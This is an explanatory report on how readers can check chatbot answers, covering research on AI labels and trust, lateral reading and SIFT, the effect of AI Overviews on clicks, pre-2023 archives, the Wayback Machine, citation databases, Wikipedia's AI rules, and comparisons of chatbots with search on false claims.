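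The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed any use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, and two had policies that banned it. Allaham and Diakopoulos had found no disclosure on any of the 200 flagged pages they checked.

Publishers have a reason not to disclose that they use AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Labelling only some AI pages could also make the unlabelled ones look more trustworthy. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes research which found that when only some items carried a credibility warning, people gave more credit to the rest, and AI labels may work the same way.

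People seem to assume that unlabelled text was written by a person. Molnar's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI* describes a study in which more than 1,300 Americans read messages such as an emailed apology. According to PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, participants who knew that AI had written the message thought the sender had put in less effort. Those who were told nothing about who wrote it credited the sender with as much effort as a confirmed human writer. Readers may be more suspicious of a web page than of a personal message like an apology.

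### What labels and links do to trust

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the experiment on reference links that Aral and colleagues describe. Its 4,927 participants were a representative sample of US adults, and it covered nine questions on subjects such as gun control, immigration and adult vaccines. All the answers came from Google's AI Overviews, but some participants saw them presented as AI results and others saw the same information presented as ordinary search results. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness. Since the information was identical, any difference in trust had to come from what people believed about its source.

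On average, participants trusted the information less when they thought AI had produced it, but this result is fragile. It was the only finding whose statistical significance changed when Li and Aral tested their results by randomly reshuffling which participants had seen which version. The finding that people were less willing to share AI results held up.

Reference links raised people's trust in the AI results just as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. Links also led people to click more and spend longer on the answers, but this extra attention didn't make them more wary of bad links.

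Uncertainty markers, by contrast, lowered trust in the answer. One version highlighted low-confidence passages in orange, and another also highlighted high-confidence passages in green. The version with only orange lowered trust more. A search company would therefore lose trust by showing where its model has low confidence, but gain it by adding broken links. Lower trust may be the right response to an uncertain answer, but participants rated each answer as a whole, so the experiment can't show whether they doubted the orange passages more than the rest.

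Other studies suggest that people discount text indiscriminately, which does not help them tell true pages from false ones. According to the title of a 2024 paper by Altay and Gilardi, listed in *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), people are sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated, even if they are true or written by a person, because they assume that AI did all the work. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) describes an experiment in which warnings about possible AI authorship lowered trust overall without clearly improving recognition.

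Studies of AI labels have had mixed results. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a UK study, found that labels lowered perceived accuracy, but it also cites experiments in which they had no significant effect on credibility or quality ratings.

### What authorship reveals about truth

The newspaper audit gives the best reason to discount AI text. The researchers checked 100 articles that the detector had labelled AI-written and 100 it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the articles labelled AI-written and 5% of those labelled human-written.

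These figures are for whole articles, but a person checking an answer usually cares about one claim. If each article made 20 factual claims and the errors were independent, about 2.6% of claims in the AI articles would be hallucinated, compared with 0.26% in the human ones. The AI rate would be ten times higher, but more than 97% of the claims in the AI articles would still be free of hallucination.

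AI-written text isn't always less accurate. In the Naver simulation, articles that a model had merged from web pages were correct more often than the originals. Accuracy depends on the material the model worked from and whether anyone checked the result, and a reader can't tell either from the style.

### Who wrote it and where the claim came from

Authorship is an even weaker guide to independence. Desai and colleagues distinguish a text's prose (its wording) from its ideas (what its author decided to say). A person or a model can supply either, so there are four possible cases for a page that seems to confirm a chatbot's answer.

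| Who wrote the wording | Where the claim came from | Value as a check on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The person's own research | Strong |
| A person | A chatbot's answer | Little or none |
| A model | A reliable document, such as a hospital leaflet | About as good as the document, if the model copied it correctly |
| A model | What the model learned in training | Weak, because models share errors |

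A reader who discounts AI prose would reject a leaflet written in it but accept a chatbot's claims once a person had reworded them. *IdeaLens* (2026) shows that such copying is hard to detect. It used 50 stories that people had written in their own words from the outline of a model's story. Two detectors of AI prose flagged none of them, and a third flagged four. A tool designed to detect AI ideas caught 68%, but it had a whole plot to analyse, and a copied date or drug dose contains no comparable pattern.

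Reporters can also copy AI-written text unknowingly. In the newspaper audit, the detector classed one local article as human-written, but the article contained a quotation apparently written by AI. The reporter had probably received the quotation from a source and may not have known that AI wrote it.

An example shows how much this strategy could achieve. Suppose a search finds 100 pages that address a question, 30 written by AI and 70 by people. Half of the AI pages and a fifth of the human pages took their claim from the chatbot's answer, so 29 are copies. The reader discards every page that looks AI-written and consults one of the rest at random. As in the earlier calculation, the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and an independent page confirms 90% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones.

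| What the reader can recognise | Pages left | Share that are copies | Likelihood ratio if the page agrees | Confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 29% | 2.9 | 96.3% |
| AI wording, as well as the 63 lecturers did | 58 | 27% | 3.1 | 96.5% |
| AI wording, without error | 70 | 20% | 3.8 | 97.2% |
| Where each claim came from | 71 | 0% | 18 | 99.4% |

A reader who recognises AI text as well as the lecturers did discards 42 pages, about 29 of them independent, and gains almost nothing. A reader who recognises AI wording perfectly gains only slightly more, because the copies made by people remain.

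The result depends on how often people copy chatbots, and the 20% used here is invented. If only 2% of the human pages were copies, recognising AI-written text perfectly and discounting it would raise the likelihood ratio from about 4.5 to 13, which would make the strategy well worth using. Detectors can't determine how often people copy chatbots, because they measure wording, and a claim that reached a reporter through a press release or an interview may have come from a chatbot without anyone in the newsroom knowing.

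The reader needs to know where the page's author got the claim, and whether the page would read differently if the claim were false. A page about Roman water clocks that quotes an ancient text gives the reader something to look up, even if a model polished the English. If a page cites no sources, the reader has to rely on what others say about its publisher, however human the writing sounds.

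## Lateral reading when the other pages may also be synthetic

After a quick look at an unfamiliar page, professional fact-checkers open new browser tabs to find out what others say about its publisher before they read further. This method, called lateral reading, works less well when the other tabs hold more text from a language model instead of information from people who know something about the publisher or the claim.

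### Fact-checkers, historians and students

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford students judge live websites. One task involved articles about bullying from two American organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional body for children's doctors, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has an estimated 200 to 500 members and broke away in 2002 because it opposed adoption by same-sex couples. At a glance, its website looks like that of a neutral medical body.

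Participants had up to five minutes for each site. They scored two points for an accurate, specific conclusion about it, one point for a vague conclusion and none for a wrong one.

| Group | Average score on the College's site | Average score on the Academy's site |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Historians | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Students | 0.16 | 0.4 |

Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Historians often thought both sites were reliable, and most students preferred the College. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and trust features that its owner controls, such as an official-looking logo. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for its name. He learned from Wikipedia that the College was a socially conservative group formed in protest at the Academy's position on adoption. The entry linked to a Boston Globe story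 and other outside reports. He returned to the article on bullying after a minute and twenty seconds.

The task suited lateral reading because other people had written about the College. Looking up the publisher helps less when an honest, little-known site gets a date wrong.

### Caulfield's four steps

Caulfield writes in *SIFT for AI* that early findings by Wineburg and McGrew influenced SIFT, a routine he developed for students and finalized by 2019. The letters stand for stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims, quotes and media to their original context. Each step is meant to be useful even if the reader stops there.

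Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, tested an earlier version of the routine in a civics course at an American public university. Four instructors taught it to 136 students and gave another 94 the usual course. The first group had six class sessions and three online assignments on checking web pages. When tested in week 10, these students were more likely than the others to read laterally and to judge correctly whether information was trustworthy.

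Caulfield is one of the paper's authors. The test came about two weeks after the last lessons, so it doesn't show whether the habit lasted. The trial also predates AI summaries, and the students practised on a web with far less machine-written text.

### What AI does to each step

To stop is to pause before believing or sharing a claim. AI summaries make this harder in one respect, because a reader who sees an AI Overview gets an answer before seeing who published what. Fact-checkers look over the search results before choosing a link, a habit known as click restraint. Caulfield often recommends waiting until journalists and fact-checkers have looked into a sensational claim. That advice is probably more useful now, because AI-written articles about an event can appear before anyone has done any reporting, as Lily Ray found during a Google update.

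Investigating the source still works well for an established publisher. It reveals less about the many small sites that carry AI text, because there may be nothing written about them. Finding nothing is a reason for caution, but a search may also find nothing about an honest hobbyist's site. With an AI Overview, the reader has to choose a sentence and investigate the page cited for it. A search for a publisher's reputation can also return an AI summary, and in the Munich case the summary confused two publishers with other companies.

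Synthetic pages most weaken the step of finding better coverage, in which the reader looks for other sources "corroborating the same information or disputing it", in wording quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). A copy always agrees with its source, so agreement from a page that may be a copy is weak evidence. Asking several chatbots has the same weakness. Tay, in *fact checking vs academic inquiry*, warns against treating their agreement as a consensus, because developers often train them on overlapping data.

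Readers can still get much of the benefit of lateral reading by looking for better coverage instead of more coverage. One article by a reporter who interviewed the people involved is worth more than ten that repeat the claim. A page that disputes the claim is also still useful, since a copy would have repeated it.

Tracing a claim to its origin works best when other pages may be synthetic, because it doesn't depend on how many pages agree. If fifty pages took a claim from one press release, a reader who follows the links should reach the release and see that all fifty rely on one source. Caulfield teaches this with a study that people took to show that chocolate improves memory. His students start from an answer in Google's AI Mode, click through to a news article, and then to the journal paper. The paper's highlights mention flavanols, compounds found in cocoa, but not chocolate. Caulfield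 says AI tools very often link to a page about a study first, so reaching the study itself can take two clicks.

Tracing fails when a page names no source, and it can end at a reference that doesn't exist. A claim that dozens of pages repeat without a traceable source deserves less confidence. But finding the origin doesn't prove the claim. The joke preprints on bixonimania contained clues that they were fake, but a more careful fake would have looked like ordinary research.

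### One question, click by click

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked people which non-primate animals were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The researchers counted bottlenose dolphins as the correct answer, based on a 2001 study. Chatbots sometimes answer "Asian elephants", because a 2006 study of them became more famous. AI summaries sometimes give "magpies", based on a 2008 study, and the researchers found support for that answer on Reddit and Wikipedia.

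Suppose a chatbot says elephants. The search results below are invented, but the three studies are real.

1. The reader types "first non-primate to recognise itself in a mirror" into Google. Leaving elephants out of the query avoids tilting the results towards the chatbot's answer.
2. An AI Overview says magpies. The reader now has two answers, at least one of them wrong.
3. The reader opens a magazine article that says elephants were first. The magazine has a good reputation, so investigating the source gives no reason to doubt it. Four more results also say elephants, and a reader who counted pages would stop here with the wrong answer.
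4. The reader instead clicks the article's link to the elephant study and sees that it dates from 2006. Scientific papers usually discuss earlier work near the beginning, so the reader looks there for other animals and finds a reference to the dolphin study.
5. The reader opens the dolphin study, which dates from 2001, and then looks up the magpie study, which dates from 2008.

The dates settle the order of these three studies, no matter how many pages give a different one. They don't rule out an even earlier study of another animal, so the answer is a little less certain than the order.

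### Whether people still open sources

Tracing takes several clicks, and AI Overviews reduce clicking. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports the randomised experiment behind the 38% fall in clicks that Xu and colleagues cite. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Chrome users in the United States, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. The extension hid AI Overviews from 374 of them and left Google unchanged for 396. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode, but many of them dropped out or got around the redirect, so the main comparison excludes this group.

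When a search triggered an overview, people who saw it made an average of 0.38 organic clicks (clicks on unpaid links to other websites), compared with 0.61 for people whose overview was hidden. That is a 38% reduction, which Agarwal and Sen later updated to 39.8%. The commonly quoted figure of about 40% is correct only for this reduction. Hiding overviews increased clicks by about 60%, because the increase is measured from the lower figure.

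People clicked no outside link in 72% of these searches when they saw the overview and in 54% when they didn't. Links inside the overviews drew only about 8% of all clicks. The two groups were equally satisfied with Google and rated the quality of its information the same. More than 95% of each group noticed no change to the search page or weren't sure. But satisfaction is a poor measure of whether people got the right answer, because someone who never learns that an answer was wrong has no reason to be dissatisfied.

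To study checking more directly, Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot was wrong about half the time. Participants could use any other source, and a button opened Google results without an AI summary. A browser extension logged the pages they opened.

On each question, 36% to 38% of participants opened no outside page. Personal habit mattered more than the question, with 82 people opening ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never opening any. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, while the accuracy of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether they checked. Those who checked mostly did their own searches, since only about 1% of the ordinary pages they visited came from chatbot links.

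In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants' answers were more often correct when they consulted more AI sources, but not when they opened more ordinary web pages. The researchers therefore suggest checking one AI tool with another. This advice looks weaker because using other AI sources predicted accuracy when the chatbot had been right, but not detectably when it had been wrong, which is when a check is most needed. Errors shared between AI tools would produce this pattern, although the researchers didn't record what the other tools answered. They also chose questions on which web pages conflict, so ordinary searching may work better on easier ones.

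In *When the source is a bot*, a smaller study at the Technion in Israel, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026) examined how, and how often, people check. In the summer of 2023, they observed 30 adults researching questions such as whether a detox diet is safe. Each person used both Google and Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot with search. On Google, all 30 consulted at least three sources, and 23 went to official ones such as health services or academic articles.

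Half of the participants opened the links that Bing Chat cited, mainly to check whether it had summarised them correctly. The same software had written the answer and chosen the pages used to check it. No participant asked why it had picked those pages or what expertise their authors had. One said, "It never occurred to me to go into the sources it gave". Most participants had little experience with AI and knew that researchers were watching, so the proportions may not apply to people searching at home in 2026.

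### Asking the AI to look again

Caulfield used to insist that SIFT needed no special version for AI, but he has changed his mind. He now recommends starting with an AI tool on unfamiliar subjects, then asking it to take a "second whack" at the question by looking at the evidence and sources again. He told NPR that this second request is almost always worth making. Checking individual sources is still part of the routine, but it comes later.

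Caulfield demonstrates this in *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal* with a social media post claiming that the company Bowlero was harming bowling leagues. He pasted the post into AI Mode, which largely restated it. He ignored that reply and asked, "What is the evidence for and against Bowlero being bad for league play?" The second reply gave arguments on both sides, including a claim that one busy Saturday of casual bowling can bring in about $60,000, more than a league brings in over a whole season. Many of the cited pages were on Reddit, so Caulfield would trace that figure before sharing it.

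The evidence that this works comes mainly from Caulfield himself. He ran more than a thousand tests while working with Google on teaching materials for AI Mode, and scored the answers with an automatic rater he built. He reports that almost any neutral follow-up improved the answers on average, and that questions about evidence were the most useful kind for his teaching. He gives no figures for the improvement. If the rater was a language model, it may have missed errors that it and AI Mode both make.

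Willison describes one of Caulfield's examples, in which AI Mode usually rejected a false claim about a photograph but sometimes accepted it. When a follow-up asked for the evidence for and against the claim, AI Mode began undecided and ended by firmly rejecting the claim. Follow-ups can therefore help, but one example isn't enough to tell how often.

Asking again for both sides probably improves the answer somewhat, because the model does more work on the question and may find pages it missed the first time. But the second answer comes from the same model, and the first answer is part of its input. The model may also retrieve the same false page.

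Asking a chatbot the same question again can improve its accuracy without providing an independent check. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. When asked again, it keeps 891 of those right answers, changes nine to wrong ones, and corrects 40 of the 100 wrong answers, which raises its accuracy from 90% to 93.1%. If it repeats the other 60 wrong answers, then 60 of its 951 unchanged answers are wrong. A reader who sees the chatbot repeat its answer should therefore be only 93.7% confident in it, compared with 99.4% after agreement from the independent page in the earlier calculation.

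A changed answer is more informative. In this example, 40 of the 49 changes are corrections, so the reader has good reason to doubt the first answer and to read the evidence behind the second. Caulfield similarly tells his students that they should eventually ground a claim in something outside the language model.

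## Pre-2023 archives and curated collections as cleaner references

One way to check a language model's answer is to compare it with text that people wrote before the model existed. A page from 2015 can't be a copy of an answer that a chatbot first gave in 2026. People looking for older text usually use 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, as the cutoff.

John Graham-Cumming, a programmer and board member of the internet company Cloudflare, compares text from before ChatGPT to low-background steel. Steelmaking uses a lot of air, which after 1945 contained radioactive traces from nuclear explosions. New steel picked up some of these traces, which disturbed sensitive radiation detectors, so detector builders looked for older steel, some of it from sunken warships. According to *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media’s Most Valuable Asset* (2025), the programmer and artist Kyle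 McDonald made a similar comparison on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. McDonald was thinking about training future AI, but the idea also applies to checking an answer.

Old steel was better than new steel only because it lacked one contaminant. Old text likewise lacks AI writing, but it can contain any mistake a person could make. Radioactivity in the air fell after countries stopped testing nuclear bombs there, so most instruments can now use new steel. By contrast, AI text on the web is still increasing, and old text goes out of date.

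Programs wrote some of the web's text before 2023, too. In 2002, a program called rambot turned US census data into short Wikipedia articles about towns, and another, Lsjbot, had created a million brief articles by 2013. But these programs filled in templates from existing data, so they couldn't make up plausible answers to arbitrary questions, as a chatbot can.

### Searching by date

Google users can limit results to a range of dates in the "Tools" menu, or add "before:2022-11-30" to a query. Slop Evader, a browser extension by the artist and engineer Tega Brain, applies a date limit automatically. In *Slop Evader*, Brain describes the project as a response to automatically generated material, much of it made to win rankings, clicks and attention. Particle News' *New Slop Evader extension lets users filter searches to the pre-ChatGPT web* reports that the extension adds Google's own date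 setting to a search and has preset options for Reddit, Quora, Stack Exchange, Mumsnet, Pinterest and YouTube. Google still ranks the results. The listed sites are useful for finding other people's experiences, but someone checking a drug dose would do better to search the whole web or a medical site with the same date limit.

The filter relies on the date Google has for a page, which can be wrong. A publisher can rewrite a 2015 article with a language model and leave the old date at the top, or put a false date on a new page. A reliable old page can also drop out of the results because its owner changed the date after fixing a typo. Pew Research Center found that most pages carry no date that software can read. An anonymous user in *Reviews for Slop Evader* complained of still getting results from 2026. One complaint is weak evidence, but there seems to be no published test of how often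 the filter gets dates wrong.

A date limit also doesn't filter out older mistakes. It would let through the hundreds of websites that called the coati a "Brazilian aardvark" before 2014, as well as the keyword-stuffed pages of the 2000s.

Searching by date is more useful for finding out when a claim first appeared. A search for "bixonimania" limited to the years before 2023 should find nothing. An established disease, even a rare one, would normally appear in such a search, so the lack of results is a good reason to doubt a chatbot that describes bixonimania as established. The test works only for things that are supposed to be old, because a real disease discovered in 2024 would also have no earlier results.

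### The Wayback Machine

The Internet Archive, an American nonprofit library, has saved copies of web pages since 1996. Anyone can paste a page's address into its Wayback Machine, choose a date and see the page as it looked then. The archive itself records when each copy was made, so a publisher can't backdate one. A reader who finds an old page through a date-limited search can open a copy from before December 2022 to see whether a sentence was already there or was added later. The reader generally needs to know the address first, because the Wayback Machine isn't built for searching the text of saved pages.

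Many old pages are missing from both the live web and the Internet Archive. The archive's *FAQ publishers blocking the Wayback Machine* cites a 2024 Pew study that found 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. About a quarter of the pages sampled from the whole decade had disappeared, and the Internet Archive found that it had saved roughly 15% of those.

Newer gaps have two causes, the first of which is technical. Gizmodo's *The Wayback Machine's snapshotting breakdown* reports that the Wayback Machine had 1.2 million copies of 100 news homepages from the first four and a half months of 2025, but only 148,628 from the next four and a half. Its director, Mark Graham, confirmed that some archiving projects had broken down in May.

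Publishers have also begun to block the Internet Archive because they fear that AI companies will collect their articles from it. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, counted news sites that disallowed at least one of the archive's crawlers in robots.txt, the file where a site's owner tells crawlers what to leave alone. They found 241 such sites in January 2026 and 382 in May, 342 of them local. Part of the increase arose because they added a crawler to their list and checked more sites by hand.

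Some of the blocks may also have no effect. Deck and Tameez included a crawler name that Graham says the Wayback Machine doesn't use, because publishers who block it believe that it does. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) likewise counted 23 major news sites blocking "ia_archiverbot", another name that he says it doesn't use. Other blocks do work. The New York Times has had what Graham calls a "hard block" since late 2025, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*, and heise online's *Fighting AI training* found that restrictions at El País and Le Monde also seem to have taken effect.

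No publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine. The fear that this happens has some basis, though, because a 2023 Washington Post analysis, cited by The Next Web, found Internet Archive data in major AI training sets.

Whether someone can still find a page from 2015 depends more on how sites restrict the Wayback Machine than on how many do. Blocking its crawler prevents new copies but needn't remove old ones. According to WIRED, The Guardian lets the crawler in but filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public pages, which can hide old copies too. Blocking crawlers will probably do the most harm to people who later look for pages published after the block, such as a reader in 2030 who wants to know what a local paper reported in 2026.

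### Two questions for an old book

A printed reference book has a fixed date. The copyright page gives the year, nobody can alter the copy on a library shelf, and it remains available even if websites block crawlers. A librarian can help find the right book. Many libraries also offer online reference works, but publishers revise those, so their dates aren't fixed. Editors usually check reference books more carefully than most people check a web page, but mistakes still get into print, as the "Brazilian aardvark" did.

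Suppose a chatbot claims that the Romans told time at night with sundials. Pliny the Elder, a first-century Roman writer, reports in his *Natural History* that Scipio Nasica set up a water clock that divided the hours of the night as well as the day. Any translation printed before 2022 will do, and nothing since could change what Pliny wrote. The reader can safely trust the book over the chatbot.

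Now suppose a reader asks a chatbot whether there is a vaccine against RSV, a common virus that can be dangerous for babies and older people, and it answers yes. A medical textbook from 2021 and a hospital's web page from early 2022 both state that no vaccine is available. That was true at the time, but US regulators approved the first RSV vaccine in May 2023. A reader who trusted the older sources would reject a correct answer, and limiting a search to pages from before 2023 would reinforce the mistake by finding more pages with the same outdated claim.

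An old source is therefore a reliable check only if the answer can't have changed since the source was published. A layperson can often judge this for a historical date but may not realise that a medical recommendation has changed. For the RSV question, a current page from a public health agency is the better choice, and AI text is less common on government sites than on the web as a whole.

If the chatbot in the RSV example wrongly answers that there is no vaccine, the old pages will match its answer. The chatbot may have learned that answer from them, because models train on decades of web pages and most pages about RSV predate the vaccine. An old page is independent of anything a model later made up, but not of mistakes the model learned from that page or others like it.

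In an invented example, a chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. It made up 60 of its 100 wrong answers and learned the other 40 from pre-2023 pages. A pre-2023 page repeats half of the learned mistakes and, by coincidence, 5% of the made-up ones, for a total of 23. A newer page also repeats half of the learned mistakes, but it repeats 30% of the made-up ones because it may have copied the chatbot, for a total of 38. Each page confirms 810 of the correct answers. An answer's chance of being right therefore rises from 90% to 97.2% when the pre-2023 page agrees with it, and to 95.5% when the newer page does. A fully independent page that confirmed the same number of correct answers but repeated only five mistakes would raise it to 99.4%, so using the pre-2023 page closes less than half of the gap between the newer page and the independent one.

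### Looking up a paper

Collections that people curate can add new science without including everything on the web. PubMed, a database run by the US National Library of Medicine, lists biomedical papers. Publishers in all fields register their papers with the nonprofit Crossref, each under a permanent identifier called a DOI. Both are free to search.

A person who gets a reference from a chatbot can search for its title in either database, or type the DOI after "doi.org/" in a browser. The title, authors, journal and year should all match, because a chatbot can attach the DOI of a real paper to an invented title. A match is much better evidence that the paper exists than an entry in Google Scholar, which can create a record from a reference in somebody else's bibliography. Publishers send Crossref the details of their own papers, so its coverage doesn't depend on crawlers.

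A missing record is harder to interpret, because PubMed covers only some subjects and many books and older papers have no DOI. Suppose a database contains 95% of real papers and none of the invented ones. If a chatbot invents 20% of its references, then out of 10,000 references the database will lack 2,000 invented ones and 400 real ones, so 83% of the missing references are fake. In 10,000 references from recent biomedical articles, about 27 would be invented at the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central. The database would also lack about 500 real ones, so only about 5% of the missing references would be fake. A missing record is therefore good reason to distrust a chatbot's reference, but a poor basis for accusing a published author of inventing one.

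These databases also can't keep out invented references that authors paste into their articles and reviewers miss. Zhao and colleagues found that these number in the thousands each month in PubMed Central. Someone who finds a reference in an indexed article still has to look up the cited paper.

A record also doesn't show that a paper is right. The Cureus article that cited a bixonimania preprint would have passed this check. PubMed marks a paper as retracted only after the journal retracts it.

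### Wikipedia's rules on AI text

Wikipedia also keeps growing, and its volunteers have gradually tightened the rules on AI. In August 2025, they let administrators quickly delete AI-generated articles that meet certain criteria (404 Media, *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*). *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* (Roth, 2025) lists DOIs that lead nowhere and invalid ISBNs among the signs of such an article.

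Anyone can check a 13-digit ISBN by multiplying its digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adding up the results. If the total isn't a multiple of ten, the number is invalid, either because somebody mistyped it or because it was never real. One in ten random numbers would also pass, so passing is only weak evidence that an ISBN is real.

On 20 March 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia broadened its ban on writing articles with large language models. The earlier rule covered only new articles written from scratch, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). Wikipedia's guideline now bans using the models "to generate or rewrite article content". Editors may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, if they review the changes and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other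 Wikipedias, under separate rules. The German-language Wikipedia has gone further, with a comprehensive ban that almost two thirds of participants supported, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

The exception for translation has already let in some errors. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes an organisation, OKA, whose translators used chatbots. Editors decided to block any OKA translator who gets four warnings within six months for adding content its sources don't support and then adds more.

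Wikipedia uses both software and people to enforce its rules on AI text. Since December 2025, a filter has logged edits that may contain AI text, and since September 2026 another has logged citations that may come from a chatbot. The site also warns people who paste in text with traces of a major chatbot. Its guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets editors undo a series of edits by someone known to use AI without reviewing each one, for example after Wikipedia has blocked that person for AI use. Anyone may restore the material after checking it against its sources.

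No total for deleted AI articles seems to be public, so it's hard to tell how well the rules work. Princeton researchers estimated that AI had written about 5% of 3,000 articles created in August 2024, before any of these rules. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a report by Wiki Education, which helps university students edit Wikipedia for their courses, counted 1,406 alerts for possible AI edits in half a year, of which 314 concerned live articles. According to a passage quoted on Hacker News (2026), in most of the articles its detector flagged, nearly every sentence with a citation failed verification, meaning that the cited source didn't contain the information. One commenter there suggested that the detector might be catching only the worst AI articles. Wiki Education's figures also cover only its own programme.

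Readers don't have to rely on enforcement, because Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of an article under "View history", with the date of each edit. They can open the version from November 2022 and check whether it contained the claim. The removal guideline describes edits from before ChatGPT's release as "very unlikely to be AI-generated", so a claim that was already there almost certainly didn't come from a chatbot. Breves's 2008 edit about the coati would also pass this test.

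## Whether people checked facts better before AI search

Limiting a search to pages from before 2023 removes most AI text, but web search often misled people before then too. Between late 2019 and late 2021, researchers at three American universities tested how searching the web to check a news story affects whether people believe it. On average, searching made people more likely to believe false stories.

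### Searching before ChatGPT

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which participants judged the most popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites, usually within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the truth.

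In the first and fifth experiments, the researchers randomly chose which participants would search. In the other three, the same people judged an article before and after searching.

| Experiment | Change in share rating false articles true | Change in share rating true articles true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles, separate groups | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. New articles, same people | +7.1 points | +2.1 points (could be chance) |
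| 3. The same articles months later, new participants | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
| 4. Articles about Covid, same people | +6.7 points | +3 points (could be chance) |
| 5. New articles, separate groups, Google only | +10.7 points | +15 points |

In the first experiment, searching increased the number of people who believed false articles by about 19%. It also raised belief in true articles, so it mainly made people more willing to believe whatever they had looked up. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false.

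In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the first ten Google results. Belief in false articles rose among people who got at least a tenth of their links from unreliable news sites, but not detectably among those who saw only very reliable ones. The researchers didn't assign people to good or bad results, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap.

The results people got depended a lot on what they typed. About 9% of queries were just the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those about false articles returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other queries. One false article warned of an "engineered famine" in the United States. Of the searches for "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered". Copying two words from the article could therefore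 lead a searcher to a data void.

The fact-checkers often disagreed about which articles were false. When Aslett and colleagues counted only articles whose verdict would have stood even if one fact-checker had changed their vote, searching still increased belief, but in two of four experiments the effect could have been due to chance. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, an experiment with 104 people, found the opposite effect. Participants' average credibility rating for misleading videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after they searched the internet. They seem to have distrusted the videos already, so they may have searched for reasons to reject them.

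These experiments support Caulfield's point that critics shouldn't compare AI search with a perfect check. Links alone left many people worse informed about false news even when language models had written almost none of the pages. But the experiments can't show whether an AI answer would have helped.

### Chatbots, summaries and links on the same falsehoods

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots, AI summaries and ordinary search results on 15 false claims spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. They wrote two questions about each claim, one neutral and one that assumed the claim was true. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, for example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. NPR collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, along with the AI summaries from the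 first three.

The chatbots debunked the false claims roughly three quarters of the time. Caulfield told NPR that a teacher "would be ecstatic" if their students did as well with a traditional search engine.

The finding that chatbots failed less often than links, and AI summaries more often, depends on what counted as a failure. NPR checked whether each AI answer began with the right answer or challenged the false premise, analysed the claim accurately at any point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three counted as a debunk, one that did none counted as a complete failure, and any other was "muddled". For the comparison with links, NPR counted failures to challenge the claim in any way, which seems to mean only complete failures.

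A page of links failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. A page with nine false articles and one accurate one would therefore pass, although a reader who opened one at random would have a 90% chance of picking a false one. A link could count as relevant even if it only gave background on the people or events involved.

The rule for AI answers was lenient in a different way, because one late caveat could keep an answer from counting as a complete failure. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

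Both rules measure whether useful information was on the screen, not whether a reader would have noticed it. They probably understate the chatbots' advantage over links, since a reader has to choose the right link but can read a chatbot's answer directly. This effect matters less if people stop reading after the first paragraph.

The poor result for summaries combines products that performed very differently. Google's AI Overview appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked the claims most of the time. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half the questions and usually failed to debunk the claims.

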